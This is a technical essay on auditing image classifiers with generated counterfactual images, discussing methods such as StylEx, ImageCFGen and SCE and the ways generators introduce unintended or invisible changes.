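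For an audit, however, requiring every difference to be necessary is too strict. The OR classifier uses both pigment and spots, but neither is necessary when the other is present. Pruning the pair until every remaining difference is necessary would remove one of them, and the audit would miss a real dependency. Pruning is better suited to finding the smallest change that alters the decision than to finding everything that affects it.

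### How StylEx tests separate attributes

All these tests need a way to change one attribute and leave the others alone. StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), was an early attempt to do this for photographs without anyone naming the attributes beforehand. It starts from StyleGAN2, a GAN that builds each picture from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Other researchers had noticed that a single coordinate often controls a single visible property. But ordinary StyleGAN2 training doesn't involve the classifier, so the coordinates may not cover the properties that the classifier uses.

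The Google researchers therefore included the classifier in the training. An encoder network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, the classifier's output for that photograph is added to the list, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from the full list. Training penalises a result that looks artificial, differs from the original or changes the classifier's score. At this stage the generator learns to preserve the score, whereas in Progressive Exaggeration the generator learns to change it.

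A search procedure called AttFind then looks for the coordinates that matter to a chosen class, such as "cat":

1. It takes images that the classifier doesn't put in that class.
2. It changes one coordinate in one direction, generates the new image and records how the raw score for "cat" changes. It repeats this for the opposite direction and for every coordinate and image.
3. It averages the effects over the images and discards any coordinate for which both directions raise the average.
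4. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

Setting images aside prevents the list from filling up with attributes that all explain the same images. To explain a single image, StylEx can either rank the coordinates by their separate effects or build a set by repeatedly adding the coordinate that has the most effect on top of those already chosen, stopping when the prediction flips. Building the set this way avoids testing all $2^k$ combinations. In an example with a diseased leaf, three changes that each had a small effect together flipped the prediction to "healthy".

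The researchers tested how often changing up to ten of the top attributes flipped the prediction, using 1,000 random images for each classifier. They compared StylEx with a version whose generator was trained without the classifier, and with an earlier method that selects coordinates by how much they differ between labelled groups of images.

| Classifier | StylEx | Classifier left out of training | Earlier method |
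|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal swelling | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Including the classifier in the generator's training made almost no difference for faces, where an ordinary generator already captures the relevant properties. It was decisive for retinas, because without it all the generated retinas were healthy, and changing a coordinate could not show which features the classifier associates with disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten attributes flipped the prediction for only a quarter of the images, and flipping 94% took 40. Forty attributes have more than a trillion combinations, too many to check the one-direction condition for all of them.

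The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants watched animations of one coordinate changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same coordinate. With StylEx, they were right 96% of the time for perceived gender (78% with the earlier method), 98% for perceived age (85%), 92% for leaves (91%) and 93% for cats and dogs (65%). Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier, and for all but one of the StylEx coordinates, every description had a word in common.

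This makes StylEx much better evidence than an unexamined pair. The classifier scores each change separately, so every attribute on the list has a measured effect. The user study is weaker evidence that each change is a single attribute. Participants named only the most prominent change, so they could all answer "glasses" for a coordinate that adds glasses and also smooths the skin, even if the classifier were responding to the skin.

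AttFind also checks less than the one-direction condition requires. If it were applied to the sign-change classifier with "malignant" as the target, it would start from benign images. Adding hair to a pale mole raises the score, so AttFind would list hair as a sign of malignancy. With "benign" as the target, it would start from malignant images. Adding hair to a dark mole lowers the score, so it would list hair as a sign of benignity. An auditor would notice the conflict only by comparing the two lists.

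AttFind's rule for discarding coordinates can drop an attribute that the classifier uses. For example, a classifier might score both unusually dark and unusually bright photographs as suspicious. Changing the brightness in either direction could then raise the average score, and AttFind would discard brightness. Building up a set of attributes can also miss two that affect the classifier only in combination, because if neither has any effect alone, the first step gives no reason to choose either.

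### Attributes that nobody can edit alone

DeGrave and colleagues say that existing techniques couldn't reliably change most of the attributes in their audit without altering something else. Their example is an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines in a mole. Erasing the mesh also tends to change how dark the mole is and how many colours it contains. The overall tint of a photograph was an exception, because a formula can shift the colour of every pixel by a chosen amount.

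Differences are much easier to test separately when they are in different parts of the image. If a pair differs in the mole and in the spots on the surrounding skin, an auditor can try copying the skin from one image into the other, taking care not to leave a visible seam. This doesn't work for attributes that overlap, such as darkness, colours and a pigment network. Bender and colleagues report that one of the leading earlier methods could separate changes only when they were in different parts of the image. Their own edits, made along single directions in a foundation model, are meant to work on overlapping attributes too. But one direction often can't flip the prediction by itself, and then they move along two at once and treat the pair as a single direction.

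Some hybrids can't exist. A mole without pigment can't have a pigment network, so no realistic image shows the network without the pigment. The classifier would still score a synthetic image of this combination, but the score might reflect only how it handles images unlike those it receives in use. Albini and colleagues describe the general conflict as a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and ones that are "true to the data". Since reliance concerns images of the kind considered, an auditor of skin-lesion classifiers has good reason to restrict the one-direction condition to combinations that could occur on real skin. The restricted condition is easier to meet, but it supports claims only about those combinations.

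When attributes can't be changed separately, the auditor can test them as a single difference. If the pigment network, the darkness and the number of colours always change together but the brown spots can change independently, the pair has two testable differences, and two edited images are enough to check both. The auditor can then say that the classifier uses the spots and that it uses something about the mole's pigmentation. One of the three pigment attributes might still have no effect on the score, or might lower it, without changing the test result.

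## Why do generators change things the classifier ignores?

A generator learns from both the classifier under audit and a collection of photographs. It is trained to alter images so that they reach a target score from the classifier and still look realistic, judged by the photographs. Attributes occur together in photographs for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If most photographs of malignant moles also show a ruler, the generator can learn to add a ruler whenever it makes a mole look malignant. An auditor who kept finding rulers in the malignant versions would then conclude that the classifier uses them, even if they had no effect on its score.

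### The training objective

The generators in the skin-lesion audit descend from the one that Singla and colleagues designed for Progressive Exaggeration. It takes a photograph $x$ and a target range of scores $c$, and returns an altered photograph $G(x,c)$. In simplified notation, training adjusts the generator to minimise

$$-\lambda_1\, D(G(x,c),\,c) \;+\; \lambda_2\, D_{KL}\big(t_c \,\|\, f(G(x,c))\big) \;+\; \lambda_3\, \lVert x - G(G(x,c),\,c_x)\rVert_1$$

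Here $D$ is the discriminator's rating, $f$ is the classifier, $t_c$ is the target score and $c_x$ is the range that contains the original photograph's score. The three $\lambda$s are weights.

The realism term comes first. It has a minus sign because a higher rating is better. The classifier term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a target of 0.95, it is zero if the altered photograph scores 0.95, about 0.05 if it scores 0.85 and about 0.49 if it scores 0.5. The reconstruction term adds up the pixel differences between the original photograph and the generator's attempt to restore it. (Singla and colleagues also penalise any change when the target range is the one the photograph already occupies.)

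DeGrave and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 1 and 3, although the original recommendation for the last was 100. A change that the generator can't fully undo is therefore penalized about one thirty-third as much. The lower weight makes the changes visible, but it also allows changes the classifier ignores.

### How a class-conditional discriminator adds idle differences

In the original method, the discriminator receives the target range $c$ along with the image. An image made for the range 0.9–1 therefore has to pass as one of the real photographs that the classifier scores between 0.9 and 1. Singla and colleagues use a discriminator whose rating has two parts:

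$$D(x,c) \approx \log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{q(c\mid x)} + \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p$ stands for probabilities among real photographs and $q$ for those among generated ones. The left-hand part is high for images that look as if they belong in range $c$. The right-hand part is high for images that are more common among real photographs than among generated ones. Their sum measures how common an image is among the real photographs in that range, relative to the generated images meant for it. The classifier influences this rating only by sorting the real photographs into ranges. Anything the photographs in a range have in common will raise the rating.

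This effect can be strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier ignores rulers, but rulers appear in 90% of the photographs it scores as clearly malignant and 10% of those it scores as clearly benign. If a generator started from equal numbers of both and never added or removed rulers, 50% of its malignant versions would have one. In the malignant range, having a ruler would then contribute $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$ to an image's rating, and lacking one would contribute $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. Adding a ruler to an image that lacks one would therefore improve its rating by 2.20. The incentive to add rulers disappears only when 90% of the generated malignant images have them.

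The other two terms do little to prevent this. The classifier term stays the same because the ruler doesn't change the score. The reconstruction term doesn't prevent it either if the generator learns to associate high ranges with rulers and low ranges with no rulers, because it can then use the range it has to return to when determining whether to put the ruler back. Comparing two altered images doesn't help, since the malignant version gains a ruler and the benign version loses one. The ruler difference therefore appears more reliably in a two-sided pair than in a one-sided pair.

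Singla and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend on the data as well as on the classifier, since a change that never occurs in real images would mean little to a doctor. That makes sense for showing a user what the images in each score range look like. It is a fault in an audit, because the auditor wants to know which attributes change the score and can't separate them from attributes that merely accompany them.

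DeGrave and colleagues therefore removed $c$ from the discriminator, so that it compares every generated image with real photographs of all scores. In the ruler example, half of the real photographs and half of the generated ones have rulers, so the discriminator could not use rulers alone to tell generated images from real ones.

### The red-dot experiment

To test the revision, DeGrave and colleagues trained a neural network to separate malignant from benign lesions in a public collection of dermoscopic images. They then trained two generators to explain this classifier, adding a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generators' training data. The dot therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly in the generators' data, but the classifier could not have learned the connection because none of its training images had the dot.

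One generator trained against a class-conditional discriminator and altered the red dot when it changed an image's score. An auditor viewing its pairs could have concluded that the classifier used red dots to recognise melanoma. The other generator trained against an unconditional discriminator and left the dot unchanged. DeGrave and colleagues also report an anecdotal impression that the second generator's images looked better.

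The experiment is good evidence that the class-conditional discriminator was a source of idle differences. It is weaker evidence that the revision removes them in general, because it uses only one planted artefact and provides example images rather than a count of how often each generator changed the dot. The dot is also easy to leave unchanged because it sits in a corner, away from the lesion. A generator can darken a mole without touching the dot, but not without touching the pigment network, which occupies the same pixels as the pigment.

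The experiment also assumes that the classifier ignores the dot. DeGrave and colleagues infer this from its training images, and say only that the classifier is unlikely to depend strongly on the dot. But networks can respond to features absent from their training images, and the dot adds a patch of red to images where colour matters. Pasting the dot onto a few hundred photographs and scoring them again would have measured its effect directly. If the dot did raise the score, it would have been correct for the class-conditional generator to change it.

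### Does an unconditional discriminator solve the problem?

It may not always do so. The discriminator no longer gets the score range, but it still gets the whole image and may be able to infer the range from that.

Suppose the classifier in the ruler example uses only pigment, scoring dark moles as malignant and pale moles as benign. In the data, 90% of dark moles and 10% of pale moles have a ruler beside them. The generator changes the pigment and leaves the rulers as they are, so its output contains all four combinations of pigment and ruler equally often.

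| Image | Real photographs | Generated images | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark mole, ruler | 45% | 25% | +0.59 |
| Dark mole, no ruler | 5% | 25% | −1.61 |
| Pale mole, ruler | 5% | 25% | −1.61 |
| Pale mole, no ruler | 45% | 25% | +0.59 |

Dark moles without rulers are five times as common among the generated images as among the real ones, so a good discriminator would learn to rate them low. Adding a ruler to a dark mole raises its rating by 2.20, the same as with the class-conditional discriminator. Leaving the score range out of the discriminator's input makes no difference here, because the range can be inferred from the pigment.

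This argument uses invented figures and assumes an ideal discriminator. If it holds, the revision should help most when the class is hard to see in the image and least when some obvious attribute reveals it. The red-dot experiment is consistent with that. A melanoma without a dot never occurred in the generators' training data, so an ideal discriminator would have rejected every such image. The actual discriminator didn't penalize these images enough to make the generator change the dot, probably because it would first have had to learn to tell melanomas from benign look-alikes, which is difficult even for dermatologists. The reconstruction penalty may also have discouraged changes to the dot. A harder test would be to plant the dot in every photograph of a dark mole, where the discriminator could easily detect its absence.

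Evidence from other work is mixed. Generative models can produce combinations that their training data lack. For example, CausalGAN, an earlier method that Dash and colleagues describe, learned from photographs of celebrities and could generate women with moustaches. But unintended changes also occur when no discriminator or class label is involved. Bender and colleagues train their diffusion model without any classifier, yet when they shift an image of a railway car in the direction for rail tracks, the model often recomposes the whole scene instead of adding rails, and sometimes no car is left. They suspect that this happens because photographs of railways fall into many separate types with few intermediate cases, but they haven't tested the idea.

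DeGrave and colleagues also retrained a generator from scratch for Scanoma, one of the five classifiers they studied. The same key attributes again varied between the benign and malignant versions, including redness of the surrounding skin and the number of colours in the lesion. For Scanoma, those attributes are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. Retraining can't rule out a bias from the photographs, because every run used the same ones.

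### When blond hair brings a change of gender

Entanglement is easiest to see in faces, because people quickly notice when a face changes in more than one way. Much of the research uses CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with forty attribute labels each. In these photographs, people with blond hair are more likely to be women, to wear heavy make-up and to be labelled "attractive". Bender and colleagues show that some methods also change a person's apparent gender and make-up when used to make their hair blond.

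They trace this to methods that have only one direction of change for each classifier. Such a method turns a face into a list of numbers and moves the list straight towards the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose one number described hair, another described gender, and the classifier's score was twice the hair value plus the gender value. The shortest route to the boundary would change gender half as much as hair. The resulting image would change both features the classifier uses at once, so an auditor couldn't tell from it that each one mattered.

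The numbers a generator takes as input rarely correspond to single attributes. Adjusting them to make a face blonder may also make it look more feminine, because the two traits occur together in the training photographs. This can happen even if the classifier ignores gender, and the auditor would see the same pair of images if the classifier used it.

Bender and colleagues' example doesn't settle which case it is. They had arranged the classifier's training photographs so that gender predicted the hair label 98% of the time. Using gender would help a classifier trained on such photographs predict the label, so it may well have responded to the change of gender in the "blond" edits.

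A later step in their study supports this reading. They retrained the classifier on counterfactual images, using a second classifier, trained on unskewed data, as a teacher. The teacher discarded images in which the hair had really changed. It kept those in which only something else had changed and gave them the original hair label, so that the classifier would learn to ignore those other changes. Retraining removed about 35% of the error on test photographs balanced for hair and gender. It would have helped little if the classifier had been using only hair.

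The same procedure with images from a one-direction method removed 5% of the error on average, but the results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be chance. One likely explanation is that an image in which hair and gender change together counts as a real change of hair, so the teacher discards it. Many of the edits were also very faint.

To separate the attributes, Bender and colleagues look for one direction per label. If each row of $Z$ holds the numbers for one photograph and each row of $S$ holds its labels, they choose the directions $\Omega$ that solve

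$$\min_{\Omega}\, \lVert Z\Omega - S\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Omega^{\top}\Omega = I$$

The constraint makes the directions perpendicular, however strongly the labels are correlated in the photographs. Moving along the hair direction therefore doesn't change the gender reading in the list of numbers. But the diffusion model still has to turn that list into a picture, and it was trained on photographs in which blond men are uncommon. Bender and colleagues keep the edited attribute within the range found in real images, but they don't otherwise limit the combination of attributes.

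Results from Bender and colleagues suggest that the directions are only partly separated. In one variant, a person judged each direction as a whole instead of each image separately. This worked as well as the usual procedure on simple images of squares, but on faces it removed 21% of the error, compared with 33% for the usual procedure. Bender and colleagues attribute the difference to directions that are less cleanly separated on faces. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their generators, which may not have separated skin tone from lighting.

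### Measuring what else changed

An auditor can measure entanglement by applying a separate classifier to the altered images. Singla and colleagues tested two smile classifiers this way. They trained one on photographs in which every smiling face was male, and the other on photographs balanced for gender. They then generated altered images for both and used a third classifier to check whether the apparent gender had changed.

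| Training photographs for the smile classifier | Gender changed in edits towards smiling | Gender changed in edits towards not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| All smiling faces male | 12% | 35% |
| Balanced for gender | 7% | 8% |

The bottom row is a useful baseline. Even for a classifier with no obvious reason to use gender, 7–8% of the edits changed gender according to the third classifier, which can also make mistakes. The edits for the biased classifier changed gender more often in both directions, and Singla and colleagues take this as evidence that their method can reveal bias in a classifier.

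That conclusion holds only if the difference comes from the classifier, not the generator. Singla and colleagues note that a GAN trained on biased images will reproduce the bias. If the generator for the biased classifier had been trained on photographs in which only men smiled, it could have changed gender even if the classifier ignored gender. Training both generators on the same balanced photographs would rule out this explanation.

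People may overlook such changes. Singla and colleagues showed crowd workers altered faces and asked whether only the smile was changing or the gender as well. They used 200 faces for each smile classifier and took the majority of eight votes. The workers chose "smile and gender" for 12.5% of the faces made for the biased classifier. The third classifier's figure was similar for edits towards smiling, but 35% for edits away from smiling. The workers also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Singla and colleagues suggest that the changes were subtle, spread over large parts of the face, and much easier to see next to images made for the unbiased classifier. An auditor of a real product would seldom have an unbiased version for comparison.

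The same approach works for several attributes at once. Singla and colleagues used a classifier that recognises youth, smiling, black hair, a fringe and the absence of a beard. They generated edits for each attribute in turn and recorded how often each of the others flipped. Ideally, only the target would change. The resulting grid can show entanglement only among labelled attributes. If smooth skin had no label, for example, the grid would not show that a generator smoothed the skin whenever it made a face younger.

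Overall similarity can be measured without naming the features that changed. Singla and colleagues used a face recognition system to check whether the altered image still showed the same person. It matched 85% of the faces after edits to the smile but only 72% after edits to age. Age affects the whole face, so some of that drop is expected. In another test, the researchers used the generator's own encoding of the images to compare each altered chest X-ray with its original and with the altered X-rays of other patients. The original was the closest match only 28% of the time, compared with 88% for edits to smiles. The generator kept the size and shape of the lungs but had trouble with the breast and the collarbones. These changes need not come from entanglement, since a generator may be unable to reproduce fine detail.

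Bender and colleagues use a more targeted check. After generating an edited image, they convert it back into numbers and test whether the target attribute changed in the intended direction. In one experiment, they had arranged the training photographs so that jets of water were associated with fireboats. Of the edits to the water jet, 109 flipped the classifier's prediction, but only 92 passed this check. In the other 17, the jet hadn't changed as intended, so something else in the image must have flipped the prediction. The check catches edits that miss their target, but it doesn't test whether other attributes stayed the same, so an image in which the jet appeared and the boat also changed colour would pass.

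### What "all else equal" means

When one attribute causes another, it isn't obvious what should stay the same, so an unintended change may not be a fault. If an auditor makes a face older, for example, the hair might have to turn grey for the picture to make sense.

Dash and colleagues distinguish three things a generator might learn about blond hair. It might learn what blond people look like in photographs, including whatever tends to accompany blond hair. It might learn to produce new faces with blond hair regardless of those tendencies, the same approach that lets CausalGAN generate women with moustaches. Or it might learn what a particular person would look like with blond hair. Only the last is a counterfactual in their sense, and it is the hardest to learn, because everything about the person that doesn't depend on hair colour must stay the same. A class-conditional discriminator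 pushes a generator towards the first of these three.

Their method, ImageCFGen, starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one attribute to another means that the first affects the second. Someone has to supply the arrows, and the method estimates the strength of each effect from labelled photographs. To edit an image, it then takes three steps:

1. An encoder takes the photograph $x$ and its attribute labels $a$ and works out a list of numbers for everything the labels don't cover, such as the shape of the face.
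2. The method sets the chosen attribute to its new value and recalculates any attributes that it affects. This gives a new set of labels, $a_c$.
3. A generator combines the original list of numbers with the new labels to make the altered image.

As a formula, the altered image is $x_c = G(E(x,a),\,a_c)$, where $E$ is the encoder and $G$ the generator.

The recalculation also preserves individual differences. Suppose hair turns grey once a person's age plus a personal factor exceeds 60. Changing a woman's age from 35 to 55 would turn her hair grey if her personal factor is 10, but not if it is zero. "All else equal" here means that the personal factor and everything else that age doesn't affect stay the same, while visible attributes that age does affect, such as hair colour, can change.

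The arrows therefore determine which accompanying changes are legitimate. Changing someone's age can reasonably turn their hair grey, but changing their hair colour should not change their gender, because dyeing hair doesn't affect gender, however often the two go together in photographs. Likewise, years of sun might cause both brown spots and wrinkles, but adding spots should not change the wrinkles. To show that a classifier relies on an attribute, an auditor has to hold everything else fixed, including the attribute's consequences.

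Dash and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes were brighter by design. When they made the strokes thicker, the brightness changed too, as it should. When they changed the digit itself, the thickness, brightness and slant stayed the same, and a separate classifier recognised the intended digit in 97% of cases.

They then examined the classifier that rates faces as attractive or not. Their graph has no arrows between hair colour, pale skin and a fringe, so each could change without the others. Because the encoder and generator don't reproduce a photograph perfectly, they compared each edited face with an unedited face that had also passed through both. They measured bias as the share of faces whose label changed to "attractive" minus the share whose label changed the other way.

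| Change to the image | Labels that changed | Share of those changing to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10% | 59% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18% | 94% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 10% | 70% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 19% | 94% | 0.164 |
| Fringe | 11% | 53% | 0.005 |
| Higher brightness | 19% | 50% | −0.001 |

Comparing black hair with and without pale skin isolates the effect of the skin, and the bias rises from 0.018 to 0.158. Paler skin also makes part of the picture brighter, but brightness alone can't easily explain the rise. In the bottom row, brightening the photographs changed as many labels in one direction as in the other, while the effect of pale skin almost always goes one way. Brightening changed nearly a fifth of the labels, yet its bias is almost zero because the changes cancel out. An auditor who looked only at the last column would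 therefore think that the classifier ignored brightness.

A causal graph doesn't guarantee that the generator changes only what it should. The discriminator in ImageCFGen receives the attribute labels along with the image, so it can favour whatever accompanies a label in the photographs, just as the class-conditional discriminator favoured rulers. Labelling the accompanying attributes helps the generator learn to treat them separately, provided that the photographs contain enough of the rarer combinations. An edit that makes skin paler could still add an attribute that nobody has labelled. Dash and colleagues asked 66 people to pick out the edited face in each of ten pairs. On average they got 5.15 right, about what they would get by guessing. So the edits look natural, but an edit that also added make-up could look just as natural.

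The method also depends on having the right causal graph. Dash and colleagues point out that two causal models can make the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular individual. They did not edit gender because social perceptions of it are too inconsistent for them to draw the graph's arrows with confidence, and they describe the method as an early prototype unfit for deployment.

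For skin lesions, a causal-graph generator would need thousands of photographs labeled for pigment networks, brown spots, hair and any other attribute of interest, as well as an agreed account of how these affect one another. It could then change only the labeled attributes. DeGrave and colleagues let their dermatologists record any difference they noticed instead of starting from a list, so that the audit could find attributes nobody had thought to label.

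## Can a prediction flip because of an invisible change or an image artefact?

Dermatologists can only record differences they can see. If a generator flips a prediction with an adversarial perturbation, their notes will omit the change responsible, and the differences they did record may have had no effect on the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They expect their counts to depend on how well the dermatologists notice each attribute, and note that a hard-to-see change can still have a large effect on a prediction. An auditor can easily see artefacts such as blobs, but may learn nothing from them about how the classifier treats real photographs.

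### How small changes add up

One of the smartphone apps in the skin-lesion audit takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers, each usually stored as one of 256 levels. Suppose that raising any one of them from the lowest level to the highest would move the log-odds by only 0.005, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. Changing every number by a single level, always in the direction that raises the log-odds, would add

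$$150{,}528 \times 0.005 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 2.95$$

This is enough to take a mole from a score of 0.18 to 0.81, and nobody could see the difference.

Now suppose the generator also visibly darkens part of the mole, lowering 5,000 of the numbers by 50 levels each. If some of these changes raise the log-odds and others lower them, mixed at random across the area, the effects largely cancel and the log-odds typically move by about 0.07. An auditor who saw the darker mole and the flipped prediction would attribute the flip to the pigment, which did almost nothing to cause it.

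Generators can learn to flip predictions with invisible changes. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) tried penalising their generator for every pixel that differed from the original image. The generator began adding noise too faint to see, and the classifier put the resulting images in the target class. These images met the requirements to stay close to the original and flip the prediction, but they gave viewers no visible change to interpret.

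Their remedy ties distances between images to distances inside the classifier. Let $x_s$ be the original, $x_k$ the altered image and $x_t$ a real image of the target class, and let $z_s$, $z_k$ and $z_t$ be the lists of numbers that represent them in the classifier's later layers. Training then aims for

$$\frac{|x_k - x_t|}{|x_s - x_k|} \approx \frac{\lVert z_k - z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_s - z_k\rVert}$$

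If the altered image has to be twice as far from the original as from the target image, as measured inside the classifier, then its pixels must also be roughly twice as far from the original's as from the target's. An image that has crossed the decision boundary must therefore look different from the original, but a faint pattern accompanying the visible change could be what flips the prediction.

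### Why realistic images don't rule this out

Adversarial perturbations can meet the requirement that altered images look real. A change of one level per colour value is no larger than the noise a camera adds, so a realistic photograph stays realistic.

A perfect judge of realism would not solve the problem either. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's score can also vary erratically from one realistic image to the next. Suppose a score depends on how dark a mole is, on a scale $d$ from 0 to 1:

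$$\text{log-odds} = 4d - 2 + 0.5\sin(50\pi d)$$

The first part is a steady trend that crosses the threshold at $d = 0.5$. The last part is a ripple that repeats every 0.04. A mole with a darkness of 0.40 scores 0.40, which is benign. At 0.41 it scores 0.53, which is malignant, and at 0.42 it scores 0.42, which is benign again. All three photographs are realistic. Starting from 0.40, a method that searches for the smallest change to flip the prediction will stop before 0.41, at a difference in pigment that no dermatologist could see.

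The requirement that the counterfactual stay close to the original image makes this worse, because it favours stopping at the first small fluctuation in the classifier's output that flips the prediction. The flip is real, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier treats darker moles in general. If the generator also made a visible change, such as to the hair, the auditor would probably attribute the flip to that change.

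### Hidden signals in reconstruction training

A penalty for failing to restore the original image encourages invisible patterns for another reason. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One of its two generators turned a photograph into a map, the other turned the map back into a photograph, and training penalised any difference from the original photograph.

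The second generator restored the photograph's details, even though a map leaves out most of them. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The roof became plain grey on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When the researchers amplified the contrast within small areas of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in places that had looked blank. The first generator had encoded the missing details in this pattern, and the second decoded them.

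Chu and colleagues then measured how fragile the code was. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as badly as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little harm, so most of the information must have been in the finest detail. The researchers could also add a faint pattern to almost any map to make the second generator produce any photograph they chose. The pattern needed became fainter as training went on, so the generator was becoming more sensitive to such patterns. They conclude that training with a reconstruction penalty amounts to a continual adversarial attack by one generator on the other.

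The generators in the skin-lesion audit are also trained with a reconstruction penalty. A generator that can store details invisibly could, for example, erase a ruler, leave a faint record of where it was, and restore it later without incurring the penalty.

It is less clear whether the stored pattern also affects the classifier. CycleGAN's second generator learned to decode the pattern during training, but the classifier under audit stays fixed and has never learned to respond to it. The penalty on the classifier's score is a greater risk because it directly rewards any pattern that changes the score, visible or not.

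DeGrave and colleagues gave the reconstruction penalty a low weight, which should have reduced the pressure to store details invisibly. Images made at higher weights showed no clear change. If those images had already flipped the classifier's prediction, an invisible change must have caused the flip, and reducing the weight would then have added visible changes without removing the invisible one. Running the classifier on the images made at each weight would show whether the prediction had already flipped at the higher weights.

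*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a way to remove hidden patterns from generated images. It uses a CycleGAN to generate microscope images of cell nuclei, which are used to train a second model to outline nuclei. A filter removes the highest spatial frequencies, which carry the finest detail, from each generated image. The second model performed better on two public datasets when trained on the filtered images. Filtering would be riskier in a skin-lesion audit because it could also remove fine details such as hairs and pigment networks, and the auditor wants to know whether the classifier uses them.

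### Testing flips on a second classifier

Bender and colleagues use a second classifier to check for adversarial flips. They train it to reproduce the original's outputs (distillation), starting from different random weights. The copy should behave much like the original without sharing the quirks that come from the original's particular weights. A change to an image that flips both classifiers' predictions therefore probably involves something both have learned, while a change that flips only the original's prediction may exploit one of those quirks.

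They compared four methods that make counterfactual images with a diffusion model: DiME, FastDiME, ACE and their own SCE. Two of the tasks used ordinary photographs of faces. In another, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag to the corner of some photographs, mostly those of smiling faces. They also used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue, and selected the training images so that all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. The table shows the share of each method's flips that carried over to the copy. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, except in the row marked "transformer", which used a different design.

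| Task | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 91.0% | 78.0% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 64.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| Smiling, planted tag | 12.4% | 14.8% | 55.9% | 100% |
| Smiling, planted tag (transformer) | 15.6% | 10.7% | 54.6% | 63.9% |
| Malignant tissue (Camelyon17) | 44.6% | 60.0% | 29.2% | 100% |

The results depend heavily on the classifier. DiME looks reliable on ordinary smiles, but once the tag was planted, seven in eight of its flips failed to carry over. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one classifier will work on another, even for the same task.

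The percentages also leave out images that a method failed to flip. On the tissue images, SCE flipped 53% and FastDiME 77.5%. SCE produced a flip that carried over in 53% of all attempts and FastDiME in 46.5%, a much smaller gap than the 100% against 60% among flipped images. The gap remains large on the planted tag with the ResNet-18, where DiME flipped 88.5% of the images but only 11% of its attempts carried over, compared with 94% for SCE.

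### Why a sound edit can fail the test

A flip may fail to carry over because the copy is imperfect. Suppose the copy's log-odds differ from the original's by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. An edit that ends 0.1 past the decision boundary will carry over about 63% of the time, even if it is a clear, visible change to an attribute that both classifiers use. An edit that ends 1.0 past the boundary will nearly always carry over. ACE's 55.9% on the planted tag could therefore be partly due to sound edits that barely crossed the boundary. Random error alone can't explain figures of 12–15%, because at least half of the edits would still carry over.

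A systematic difference between the two classifiers could explain them. In the Camelyon17 training images, the type of tissue and the hospital always go together, so a copy can match the original on every one of them while giving the two a different weight. Code each attribute as +1 for what goes with malignancy and −1 for what goes with benignity, and suppose the classifiers are

$$\text{original: } 1.5(\text{tissue}) + 1.0(\text{hospital}) \qquad \text{copy: } 1.0(\text{tissue}) + 1.5(\text{hospital})$$

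The original and the copy both give log-odds of +2.5 or −2.5 on every training image. Changing only the tissue in a malignant image lowers the original's log-odds to −0.5, which flips its prediction, but lowers the copy's only to +0.5, which doesn't. The edit fails the test even though it changed only one attribute and the original does use that attribute. The same could happen with smiles and copyright tags if they nearly always appeared together.

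Later results from the same group suggest how often sound edits fail the test. In their 2026 work on foundation models, Bender and colleagues repeated it in a different set-up and added two methods that don't use the classifier's gradients. These methods move all images along the same few directions, so their flips are unlikely to depend on accidents in the weights, yet only about 62–63% of their flips on the tissue images carried over. DiME's 53.2% is not far below that, so it is weak evidence of adversarial flips. ACE's much lower 33.6% is stronger evidence of them.

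In the repeat, SCE's share on the tissue images fell from 100% to 78.9%. DiME, ACE and SCE had only one run each on the tissue images and on faces, because each run takes days of computing, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to chance.

### Why an adversarial flip can pass

The opposite mistake is also possible, because two networks that learn from the same images can share some weaknesses, and a perturbation that exploits a shared weakness will flip both networks' predictions. In their 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues therefore call scores of this kind "necessary but not sufficient", and give more weight to whether the images help repair a faulty classifier.

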